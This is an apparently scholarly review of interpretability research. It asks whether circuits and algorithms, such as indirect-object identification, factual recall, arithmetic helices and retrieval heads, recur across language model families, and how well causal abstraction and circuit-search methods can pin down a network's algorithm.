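The circuits that identify the indirect object mostly contain the same classes of attention heads across models, but the circuits in larger models have more heads, and a circuit can lack one of the classes. Individual heads do not correspond in a fixed way from one model to another, and in Pythia-160M the same head can change function during training.

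This agreement may look stronger than it is, because the later teams searched for the heads that Wang and colleagues had already described. Pythia's shares partly address this concern, since a very different mechanism would have lowered them. Nobody has published similar shares for OLMo, Qwen or Gemma. The evidence for a common IOI algorithm is therefore good for GPT-2, Pythia and CPM, but studies of the newer families have shown only that they depend on different heads.

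## Which other mechanisms recur across families of language models?

Researchers have also compared how language models recall facts, add numbers, process code and find information in long texts. These comparisons cover newer families such as Llama and Qwen better than the work on indirect objects does, but few trace a mechanism step by step in more than one model.

### Factual recall in GPT and Mamba

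To complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris", a model needs a fact that isn't in the prompt. Researchers first traced how this works in GPT models and described two steps:

1. MLPs in early layers add information about the Eiffel Tower to the vector at "Tower", the last token of the subject.
2. Attention heads in later layers extract the answer and bring it to the end of the prompt.

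Mamba has neither MLPs nor attention heads, so it can't use the same circuit. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tested whether it goes through the same steps. They ran Mamba-2.8B on prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" and saved its activations. They then replaced Jordan with Pelé, which changed the answer from "basketball" to "soccer", and restored the saved activations at one position and layer at a time. For each one, they calculated:

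effect = (probability of "basketball" after restoring − probability with Pelé) ÷ (original probability − probability with Pelé)

As in GPT models, restoring activations across 400 facts had a large effect at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in the later layers. The effect shifted sharply from the subject to the end of the prompt after layer 46.

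Mamba's components are harder to match to a transformer's. In Pythia-2.8B, a transformer the same size as the Mamba model, the MLP outputs had an effect at the subject but not at the end of the prompt. The output of Mamba's state had a strong effect only at the end, much like attention. But no part of Mamba had a strong effect only at the subject, where the MLPs act in a transformer. Mamba therefore follows the same order of steps as transformers, but it doesn't divide them as cleanly between components.

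Sen Sharma and colleagues could also edit facts in Mamba with a small change to a single weight matrix, for example so that the model names Emmanuel Macron as the president of England. Changing any one of three matrices worked across a range of early and middle layers. This is only weak evidence about where Mamba stores facts, because earlier work on transformers had shown that the best place to edit a fact is often not where interventions indicate it is stored.

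### Early attention in Qwen

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested the first step of the GPT account in 17 transformers with 124 million to 14 billion weights, from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models are not an independent family, because they are Qwen and Llama models with further training and mostly behaved like the models they came from.

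The researchers first added random noise to the subject's vectors, then restored the output of attention or the MLP in individual layers. In GPT and Llama models, restoring the early MLPs at the subject's last token helped most. In Qwen models, restoring early attention also had a large effect, which stood out clearly in the 1.5-billion-weight model.

In a second test, they restored the subject's vector but prevented either attention or the MLP from responding to it, in the layers where each had seemed most important. The table shows how much of the benefit of restoring the vector each intervention removed.

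| Model | Attention blocked | MLP blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, the MLPs matter far more than attention in all four models, including the two based on Qwen. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, because information can take another route when one attention layer is blocked. In a third test, they set the output of attention or the MLP to zero in five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens were related to the subject. Zeroing early attention greatly reduced this count in most Qwen models, and they conclude that Qwen stores many of its facts there.

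The experiments show that Qwen needs early attention to recall facts, but they don't show that early attention stores those facts. Restoring attention would also help if early attention helped to identify the subject and the MLPs then looked up facts about it. Blocking the MLPs would still do the most damage in that case. Early attention may also matter for nearly everything Qwen does. When Venkatesh removed one group of first-layer heads from Qwen2.5-1.5B, it ruined both the model's factual answers and its ability to identify indirect objects.

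The split between families isn't absolute either. Early attention also contributed in GPT-2 Large, and in Llama 3.2 3B the third test pointed to attention although the first had not. The researchers found no single cause. The pattern in Qwen remained when they used only single-token subjects, and neither MLP size, number of heads nor vocabulary size predicted which models rely on early attention. Llama and Qwen both use grouped-query attention, so that can't explain the difference between them.

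### Addition on a helix

Small networks that learn modular addition place numbers on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that pretrained language models do something similar for ordinary addition. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98% right, GPT-J 81% and Pythia 77%.

In their account, a model represents a number a by the number itself and its position on four circles:

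a, cos(360° × a / T) and sin(360° × a / T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The whole arrangement is called a generalised helix because a line combined with a circle makes a helix. On the circle with period 10, 37 and 7 are both at 252°, so this circle encodes the last digit. The circle with period 2 encodes whether the number is even.

They traced the calculation in detail only in GPT-J, which has 28 layers (counting from 0):

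1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token.
2. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for a + b.
3. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into logits.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted an activation for the right one. The real activation raised the logit of the right answer by up to 8.3. An idealised version containing only the helix raised it by up to 7.2, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix's circles to add.

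The evidence that the models run the Clock is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step in which the Clock must multiply the sines and cosines of a by those of b. The helix for a + b also accounted for less of the computation in Llama than in the other two models, which Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest is because Llama has a different type of MLP.

### A bag of heuristics

The earlier *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues instead that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a coherent algorithm. Individual MLP neurons apply simple rules. In Llama 3 8B, for example, one neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when an operand is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder. For "226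 − 68 =", each of these neurons adds a little to the logit of 158, and together they add enough to make it the model's answer.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the behaviour for each operation. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule, though a match had to cover only 60% of the problems that most activated the neuron. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems.

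*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) treats the two accounts as opposed, while *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites both as evidence that language models represent numbers on several circles. The second reading fits the data better. Suppose that when a model adds 36 and 58, one neuron raises the logits of numbers from 90 to 99 and another raises those of numbers that end in 4. Then 94 gets the highest logit. We can describe the first neuron as a rule about ranges or as a peak on the circle with period 100, and the second as a rule about last digits or as a peak on the circle with period 10. Both studies also found that attention brings the numbers to the last token and that MLPs do the arithmetic.

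*Arithmetic in the Wild* provides the best evidence that the rules work together. The 28 neurons it identifies in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B fall into separate groups, each of which computes the sum on a circle with one period. Removing all 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the remaining neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. Two of the 28 respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and removing them shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers.

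One of the errors also fits the circles. The researchers took the activation that Llama uses to compute "six months after August" and inserted it into an ordinary addition problem. The model often answered 14, as expected, but sometimes answered 114. Both numbers have the same position on each of the model's circles, which have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A collection of unrelated rules wouldn't obviously lead to this mistake.

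Llama's MLPs could also multiply, since each neuron computes two values from its input and outputs their product. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons took one value from each number being added. But none of them did so in ordinary addition, perhaps because the two numbers are already partly combined by layer 18.

The two accounts therefore conflict less about what the neurons do than about whether to call it an algorithm. The models' errors don't settle this, because both heuristics and imprecise circles would produce them. The heuristics account has a wider scope. Nikankin and colleagues applied it to all four arithmetic operations, whereas the helix left out some of the information GPT-J uses for multiplication and division.

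### Digits and periods in other models

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) reports separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B. For example, if the units group handles only the last digit, replacing its activations during 347 + 231 = 578 with those from 261 + 512 = 773 should change the answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed the answer exactly as predicted in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 69% for the hundreds. The rates were similar in OLMo 2 7B (44%, 54% and 52%) but lower in Llama 3 70B (24%, 15% and 34%).

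These groups are compatible with the helix, since the last digit is the position on the circle with period 10. They are also very large, and about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of them. The experiment therefore doesn't identify a compact circuit, though it does show that the model handles digits somewhat separately. The main tests also excluded sums that require carrying.

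Baeumel and colleagues also report separate groups in Gemma 2 9B, which splits a number such as 347 into single digits. The other three models treat it as one token, so the separation does not appear to depend on how a model tokenizes numbers.

Researchers have compared many more model families on how they represent numbers than on how they add them. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied the vectors that eight OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 models assign to number tokens. The vectors had the same 63 strongest frequencies in all eight models. Distances between number vectors also matched better across models than distances between the vectors of randomly chosen tokens did, although the Phi models matched the others less closely.

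Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found strong periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, state-space models such as Mamba, and even GloVe and FastText, older methods that only assign vectors to words. But the same periods appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A model could therefore learn these periods without learning anything useful about remainders.

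Fu and colleagues trained several architectures with about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens and tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its vector. The classifier's Cohen's kappa was 0.85 for a transformer and 0.78 for Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model, but close to 0, the level of guessing, for an LSTM, an older recurrent design. The LSTM's vectors had a stronger period of 10 than the transformer's, but larger variations between numbers with the same last digit obscured it. The classifier could read the digit once the LSTM was given residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it.

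This result limits what we can conclude from matching frequencies. Two models can have the same periods in their number vectors even if only one can use them to add. Interventions like those in GPT-J and Llama are therefore much better evidence of a shared algorithm, but they have been done on far fewer models.

Language models also seem to reuse the same neurons for arithmetic presented in different formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, studied three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. Within each model, symbolic sums, word problems and Python code relied on a shared set of neurons. When a model solved an addition or subtraction in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors. All three models belong to one family,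 so this is evidence of reuse within a model and across sizes, but not across families.

### Code in Python and Rust

*What, Where, and How* studies two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. For each programming concept, such as a "for" loop, it uses 50 prompts that contain the concept and keeps the MLP neurons that are strongly active in all of them. It then discards neurons that are also active when the concept's keyword appears elsewhere, such as the word "for" in a comment. The remaining neurons respond to the concept, but they aren't a full circuit because the set leaves out how they are connected.

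The study ranked concepts by the share of neurons specific to each one, and the two models' rankings correlated at 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. The signal was clearest around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen, but in layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek.

Seven pairs of concepts play the same role in both programming languages. For each model, the table shows the number of neurons shared by the two concepts in a pair, as a percentage of the smaller concept's set of neurons.

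| Role | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration | 53% | 34% |
| Branching | 52% | 27% |
| Return | 50% | 18% |
| Type definition | 43% | 15% |
| Loop control | 33% | 29% |
| Module import | 25% | 13% |
| Function definition | 15% | 4% |

DeepSeek shares nearly twice as much on average, but the order is the same in both models except for loop control, which is fifth in DeepSeek and second in Qwen. The rank correlation is 0.79, a rough estimate because there are only seven pairs. Some of the difference in the amount may come from the method, which applies the same cut-off for a "strongly active" neuron to both models even if one has larger activations overall.

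In Qwen, nine Rust keywords related to types and their properties had strongly overlapping sets of neurons, but the study detected no such cluster in DeepSeek. The causal evidence is limited to Python in Qwen. Removing a concept's neurons clearly had the expected effect for "import", "try", "while" and "assert". The effect was marginal for two other concepts, and for "break", removing random neurons did more damage than removing the concept's own neurons.

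### Retrieval heads

When a model has to find one sentence in a very long text, a small number of attention heads, called retrieval heads, search for the relevant passage and copy its tokens to the output. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) reports these heads in four transformer families and at six model sizes. Disabling a random selection of other heads did not affect the models' ability to find the sentence.

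Models given further training, including a chat version of Qwen and a Llama 2 model adapted to longer texts, used the same retrieval heads as the originals. As with the DeepSeek models in the work on factual recall, this shows that a mechanism survives further training, but not that it develops independently in different models. The presence of retrieval heads in all four model families is better evidence for universality.

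The 2025 work on other architectures suggests that retrieval recurs more consistently than the component that performs it. Falcon-Mamba retrieves information without attention, while the hybrids that Michalak and Abreu tested rely entirely on attention for retrieval.

### What carries over between families

Mechanisms recur most reliably when the task or the training text makes them almost unavoidable. A model can't look up a fact about a subject before it has identified the subject, and text written in base 10 favours number representations with periods of 2, 5 and 10 whatever the architecture. The components involved, their number and their layers vary much more. A researcher who has studied one model can expect another to represent numbers on circles or to have attention heads for retrieval, but has to locate them again. Similarly, a fact-editing method designed for GPT's early MLPs may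 need adjusting for Qwen.

There is also less evidence for the more specific claims. Researchers have found the same periods in the number vectors of more than a dozen models, but they have tested the helix for a + b in only three and followed it through individual components mainly in GPT-J. For factual recall, they have compared the important positions in many models but have not fully traced how any newer family looks up a fact. Language models from different families clearly share representations and some broad steps, but researchers have mostly not tested whether they also share the detailed algorithms.

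## Can the algorithm inside a single network be pinned down?

To say that two networks run the same algorithm, we need to know which algorithm each one runs. Researchers who studied the same kind of network on the same group disagreed about which algorithm it learned. Better tests might settle such disagreements, but a single network can pass the standard tests for several algorithms at once.

### Causal abstraction

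The most precise definition of what it means for a network to run an algorithm is causal abstraction, which builds on interchange interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to address an older question in philosophy: when does a physical system, such as a brain, carry out a particular computation? An early answer was that we must be able to map the system's states onto the states of the computation. Critics objected that this is too easy, because with enough freedom in the mapping, almost anything carries out almost any computation. Causal abstraction also requires the two to respond to interventions in the same way:

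1. Match each variable in the algorithm with its own group of neurons.
2. Choose a rule that translates the group's activations into a value of the variable.
3. Change the activations, run the network, and translate the result. It must match what happens when the same change is made in the algorithm.

For example, suppose an algorithm receives four bits. It checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and outputs 1 if both checks give the same result. For 1, 0, 1, 1, the checks give 0 and 1, so the output is 0. In a small network that implements this algorithm, two neurons do the first check by computing ReLU(first bit − second bit) and ReLU(second bit − first bit). Both are 0 if the bits are equal, and otherwise one is 1, so we can translate equal activations as a check result of 1 and unequal ones as 0. If we run the network on 1, 0, 1, 1 but overwrite these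 two neurons with their activations for 1, 1, the output should change to 1.

Researchers usually test this on a sample of inputs. They report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

Whether two programs count as the same algorithm can depend on which translations we allow between them. Suppose a second program stores the result of the first check and the final answer, then outputs the answer. For 1, 0, 1, 1, it stores 0 and 0. These are equal, so comparing them gives 1, the result of the second check. The same comparison gives the second check for every input, so a translation that can combine stored values turns the second program into the first. If we have to translate each stored value separately, the programs are different, because overwriting the first check changes the output of the first program but not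 of the second.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria lead to a single explanation. They used networks small enough to list every candidate. Their main example was an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler logic gates. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or check separately for each of the two input combinations that make XOR 1.

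The researchers ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 parts, or circuits, that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed every way to interpret its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, and 45,543 in total.

They then worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that match its variables. They tried two algorithms, and both fit the network with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 different ways.

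These totals exaggerate the problem for comparing algorithms, because they count one algorithm found in different neurons as several explanations. More seriously, two algorithms with different intermediate steps both passed a causal test perfectly.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm to the network rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one way to fit an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

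Some of the ambiguity probably arises because the task is so simple. XOR has only four possible inputs, so few interventions could rule out a wrong algorithm. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. The ambiguity might therefore be smaller in networks that do more with the same neurons, but nobody can check this in a language model by listing all its explanations.

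Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations may not matter if each one correctly predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. For example, physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The ambiguity does matter, however, for deciding whether two networks share an algorithm. If two algorithms fit network A and only one of them fits network B, a researcher who tests only the other one on A will report a difference that may not exist.

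### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Méloux and colleagues had to search for algorithms that fit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can be as complicated as we like, *every* algorithm that solves the task fits every network that solves it. The proof needs a few conditions, which the researchers consider realistic:

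- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order.

The second condition matters most. If every input has its own activations, a complicated enough translation can identify the input from them and look up the value that any given algorithm would compute. After a swap, the translation has to turn the new value back into activations, and the third condition ensures that it can produce ones that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. Because the translation can supply the algorithm's values itself, the fit provides no evidence about which algorithm the network uses.

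Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such translations in practice. They used a simple algorithm for indirect-object identification (IOI), which chooses the right name using one variable that records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. They looked for this variable in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights, using a small neural network as the translation. Interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights. An untrained model can't be running any algorithm for IOI, so a perfect score in this case is not evidence that the model runs this one.

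The obvious reply is to restrict the translation, and many researchers allow only linear ones, which can rotate the activations before reading off a variable but can't compute anything complicated. With this restriction, the score for the 410-million-weight model stayed low at first, then rose roughly as the model learned the task. We'd expect this from a test that measures something about the model. Earlier comparisons of language models mostly swapped the outputs of whole attention heads or MLPs, which is also a strong restriction, so the proof doesn't undermine them.

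But restricting the translation assumes something about how networks store information. If a network stores a variable in a more complicated way, a linear translation will miss it, and researchers may wrongly reject the right algorithm. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even they may learn part of the answer. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a translation may be.

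Testing on new cases rules out translations that merely memorise the answers, though it doesn't guarantee a unique algorithm. When the team used different names for training and testing, the flexible translation failed on the new names. Geiger and colleagues similarly argue that we should judge translations by whether they generalise and support predictions.

### Many circuits in one language model

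Language models are too large for an exhaustive search, but researchers can search for a circuit several times and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) did this for five Pythia models on a task that requires induction. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again, and must continue with the target.

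They used words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and a mixture of all four. For each of these five conditions, they drew three sets of words and ran an automated search for a circuit on each set. The search removes connections between components one at a time and keeps only those whose removal noticeably changes the output. Across the five models, this produced 75 circuits.

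The table shows how similar the circuits were. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The last column shows how much of a full circuit's accuracy remained when the researchers kept only the connections found in all five conditions.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy kept by the shared connections |
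|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% |

Circuits for the same condition differed almost as much as circuits for different conditions, so we can't conclude from the last column alone that larger models use different mechanisms for rare and common words. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches within a condition, even though each circuit worked about equally well on the words used to find the others.

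Requiring a connection to appear in all five conditions was also too strict. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy. Adding connections found in only one condition to the shared ones improved accuracy in other conditions 81 to 97% as much as in their own, so these connections were not specialised either.

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits are different samples from one mechanism with redundant routes. When either of two connections is enough, the search removes one and keeps the other, and a small change in the input can determine which one it keeps. The same redundancy let GPT-2 small identify the indirect object without its usual name movers.

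To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. The circuits for copying and recall overlapped by only 0.21, while circuits from repeated searches on just one of these tasks overlapped by 0.79. Adding the connections specific to one task did not help with the other. These results make the lack of specialisation in Pythia much more convincing.

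The team also swapped activations between frequency bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time, whether or not the words came from the same band. But the team made these swaps in late layers, where the model may already have found the answer. If so, the result shows only that the model stores the answer in the same form for rare and common words, not that it uses the same mechanism to find it.

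Components were more stable than connections. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, accuracy was very low with the shared connections alone, but rose by 85 percentage points when the researchers also restored every other outgoing connection from the same components. Researchers will therefore find more agreement when they compare attention heads than when they compare connections, partly because comparing heads is a more lenient test.

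### Components are stable but not specific

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether a circuit is the same for every example of a task (consistency) and whether it differs from the circuits for other tasks (specificity). They studied five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, IOI and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components (attention heads and whole MLPs) that seemed most important. The task's circuit was the set of components selected for at least half of the examples. They then repeated this with individual MLP neurons as the components.

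| | Attention heads and MLPs | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity: extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs were very consistent, but removing the addition circuit, for example, damaged other tasks about as much as removing their own circuits did. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLPs. The model probably needs them for almost anything it does.

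Neuron circuits were specific but changed from one example to the next, though the algorithm may have stayed the same. If Llama adds using neurons that each respond to a certain range of results, sums with results in different ranges will activate different neurons even when the model follows the same steps.

The search method affected which circuit was found more than the task did. Two methods found circuits for the *same* task that overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while the circuits the first method found for *different* tasks overlapped by 0.56. If one team uses the first method on Llama and another uses the second on Qwen, their circuits could look very different even if the models work in the same way.

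Shared components are also weak evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm, unless unrelated tasks share fewer components. The overlap in GPT-2 medium between IOI and naming an object's colour passes this check, because few of the components used for an unrelated task, choosing a larger number, were also in the IOI circuit.

### When the sentence changes

The standard account of IOI is that the model rules out the repeated name. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan et al., 2024) tested this account on sentences that repeat both names. In one example, "Mary was happy" comes between the part where John and Mary go to the store and the part where John gives the drink. A model that rules out every repeated name would have no name left to choose. GPT-2 small still favored the correct name ("Mary" in this example) by an average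 of 2.1 logits, down from 3.5 on the standard sentences. If we consider only the two names, a lead of 2.1 gives the correct one a probability of 89%.

Surprisingly, the known IOI circuit did better than the whole model, with a lead of 2.7. When "Mary" appeared three times, the circuit's lead was 3.2 and the model's only 1.2. This happens because researchers test a circuit by replacing all activity outside it with averages, and in this circuit, only the second "John" can affect the heads that detect repetition. These heads therefore can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too, so the test itself reveals which name to rule out. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

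When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the two kinds of altered sentence, they found all the same heads as in the original circuit, and 92% and 85% of the connections overlapped. So researchers can correctly identify the heads in a circuit and still describe its algorithm incompletely.

Even among standard IOI sentences, the circuit can differ from one sentence to another. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence by finding the signals that cause each head to attend where it does. The sentences varied in name order and used 15 wordings. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups by name order, while Pythia-160M's fell into more groups, mostly by wording.

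In GPT-2 small, one name mover receives very different signals in the two groups. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover responds to this mark. It can't use the mark when the right answer is the first name, as in "Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", so it relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, so they are only suggestive, but the grouping doesn't depend on them.

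Whether GPT-2 small has one IOI algorithm or two depends on the level of description. In both groups, the name mover copies the name that the earlier heads direct it to. The cues for finding this name differ between the groups, so a more detailed description would need two versions.

### A baseline for differences between models

We can pin down a network's algorithm only after deciding how detailed the description should be and which translations between network and algorithm to allow. Even then, the circuit researchers find depends on the search method, the prompts and chance. A difference between two models' circuits is evidence of different algorithms only if it is larger than the differences the same procedure finds within each model.

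In Pythia-1.4B, for example, two searches under the same condition overlap by only 0.39. An overlap of 0.39 between searches in two checkpoints of that model would therefore be no evidence that the circuit had changed. Models with different architectures have no matching connections to count, so researchers have to compare the roles of components or the effects of interventions. They can still repeat the procedure on several sets of prompts to see how much these results vary.

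Few of the comparisons of large models do this. Xu applied the same procedure to Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE and found that different types of head matter most for IOI, so the differences can't come from using different procedures. But circuits in a smaller Pythia model vary with the wording, so it would be useful to know whether the ranking of heads in each model stays the same when the sentences change.

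The procedure is much less likely to explain the differences between attention and Mamba in associative recall. Arora and colleagues restored activations at positions chosen in advance, so they did not have to select a circuit, and the results were close to all or nothing.

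## Can two networks be compared without first explaining either?

To compare two networks, researchers usually explain each one and then compare the explanations. This takes a lot of work, and since several explanations can fit one network, the explanations may differ even if the networks don't. A few newer methods compare networks more directly. They still need a standard for what counts as the same algorithm, and computer scientists haven't agreed on one even for ordinary programs.

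### When are two programs the same algorithm?

In 2001 the logician Richard Shore asked for a precise rule for deciding when two programs express the same algorithm, rather than just compute the same function. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argued in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no such rule exists.

One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two others. The textbook version repeatedly divides the larger number by the smaller one and keeps the remainder. For 30 and 12, the first remainder is 6, and 12 divided by 6 leaves 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version subtracts instead, going from 30 and 12 to 18 and 12, then 6 and 12, then 6 and 6. Most mathematicians would call both versions the Euclidean algorithm. But the subtraction version takes more steps, and a child who hasn't learned division can use it.

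Blass and colleagues conclude that whether two algorithms count as the same depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who runs the program may care about the number of steps, while someone who uses the algorithm in a proof cares about the underlying idea.

Fixing the purpose doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose you sort a stack of exams by dividing it into piles of a certain size, sorting each pile by inserting one exam at a time, and then merging the piles. This is merge sort if each pile has one exam, and insertion sort if a single pile holds the whole stack. Going from five exams per pile to six hardly seems to change the algorithm, but enough small changes turn one algorithm into the other. Any yes-or-no rule for whether two algorithms are the same would have to draw a line somewhere between them.

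Later work has proposed more limited standards. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm by the traces its programs leave when they run, so two differently written programs can count as the same algorithm. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its title with the earlier paper, uses a metric, or measure of the distance between algorithms. A graded measure suits the exam example better, and it also suits networks, which may share only some steps.

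### Telling one network's variants from another's

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a graded test that doesn't require a description of either network's algorithm. Their idea is that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all these networks, so the test uses a sample:

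1. Find the parts of network A that don't matter for the task, and change them in various ways. This produces variants of A that should still run the same algorithm.
2. Do the same for network B.
3. Take two variants of A and one of B, and record their activations on the same inputs. Measure how well a linear map can convert one set of activations into another, in both directions.
4. Check whether the two variants of A are more similar to each other than a variant of A is to the variant of B.
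5. Repeat this many times, and then do the same with two variants of B and one of A.

If p is the share of comparisons in which A's variants are closer to each other, and q is the same share for B's variants, the score is:

congruity = 1 − |p + q − 1|

If the networks are equivalent, a variant of A should be as similar to B's variants as to A's own. Both shares are then about 0.5, and the score is about 1. If each network's variants are always closer to each other than to the other network's variants, both shares are 1 and the score is 0.

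The formula has a weakness, because p = 1 and q = 0 also gives a score of 1. This could happen if A's variants are nearly identical and B's are scattered around them in different directions. Each variant of B would then be closer to A's variants than to B's other variants, even though we could easily tell the two groups apart. Reporting p and q separately would reveal such cases.

Researchers still have to choose a level of description. Sun and Toneva prove that without one, any two networks with the same outputs would count as equivalent, because we could describe each as a single step from input to output. In their test, researchers set the level by choosing the changes in steps 1 and 2. For example, if they change only unused attention heads, they treat everything the remaining heads do as part of the algorithm.

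### Permutations, names and parts of speech

To check the test on networks with known algorithms, Sun and Toneva chose the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six methods in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Four start by sorting the list. One of the four puts the list in descending order, adds each number's position (counting from 0) to the number, and checks whether the results are all equal. For example, the shorter list 3, 1, 2 becomes 3, 2, 1 after sorting and 3, 3, 3 after the addition, so the answer is yes. The other two methods look for duplicates. One replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, which turns 1, 2, 2 into 0, 1, 1, and the repeated 1 shows that the answer is no.

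The researchers compiled each method's program into a transformer, then trained 100 other transformers to reproduce its intermediate steps. These 600 networks had two to six layers and vectors of 32 to 2,048 numbers, and all were at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same method had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting methods, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting methods.

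This is good evidence that the test can detect a shared algorithm despite large differences in network size. The intermediate score also makes sense, since the sorting methods share their first step and differ in what they check afterwards. But training forced these networks to follow prescribed steps, which may have made their activations more alike than those of networks that find the same method on their own.

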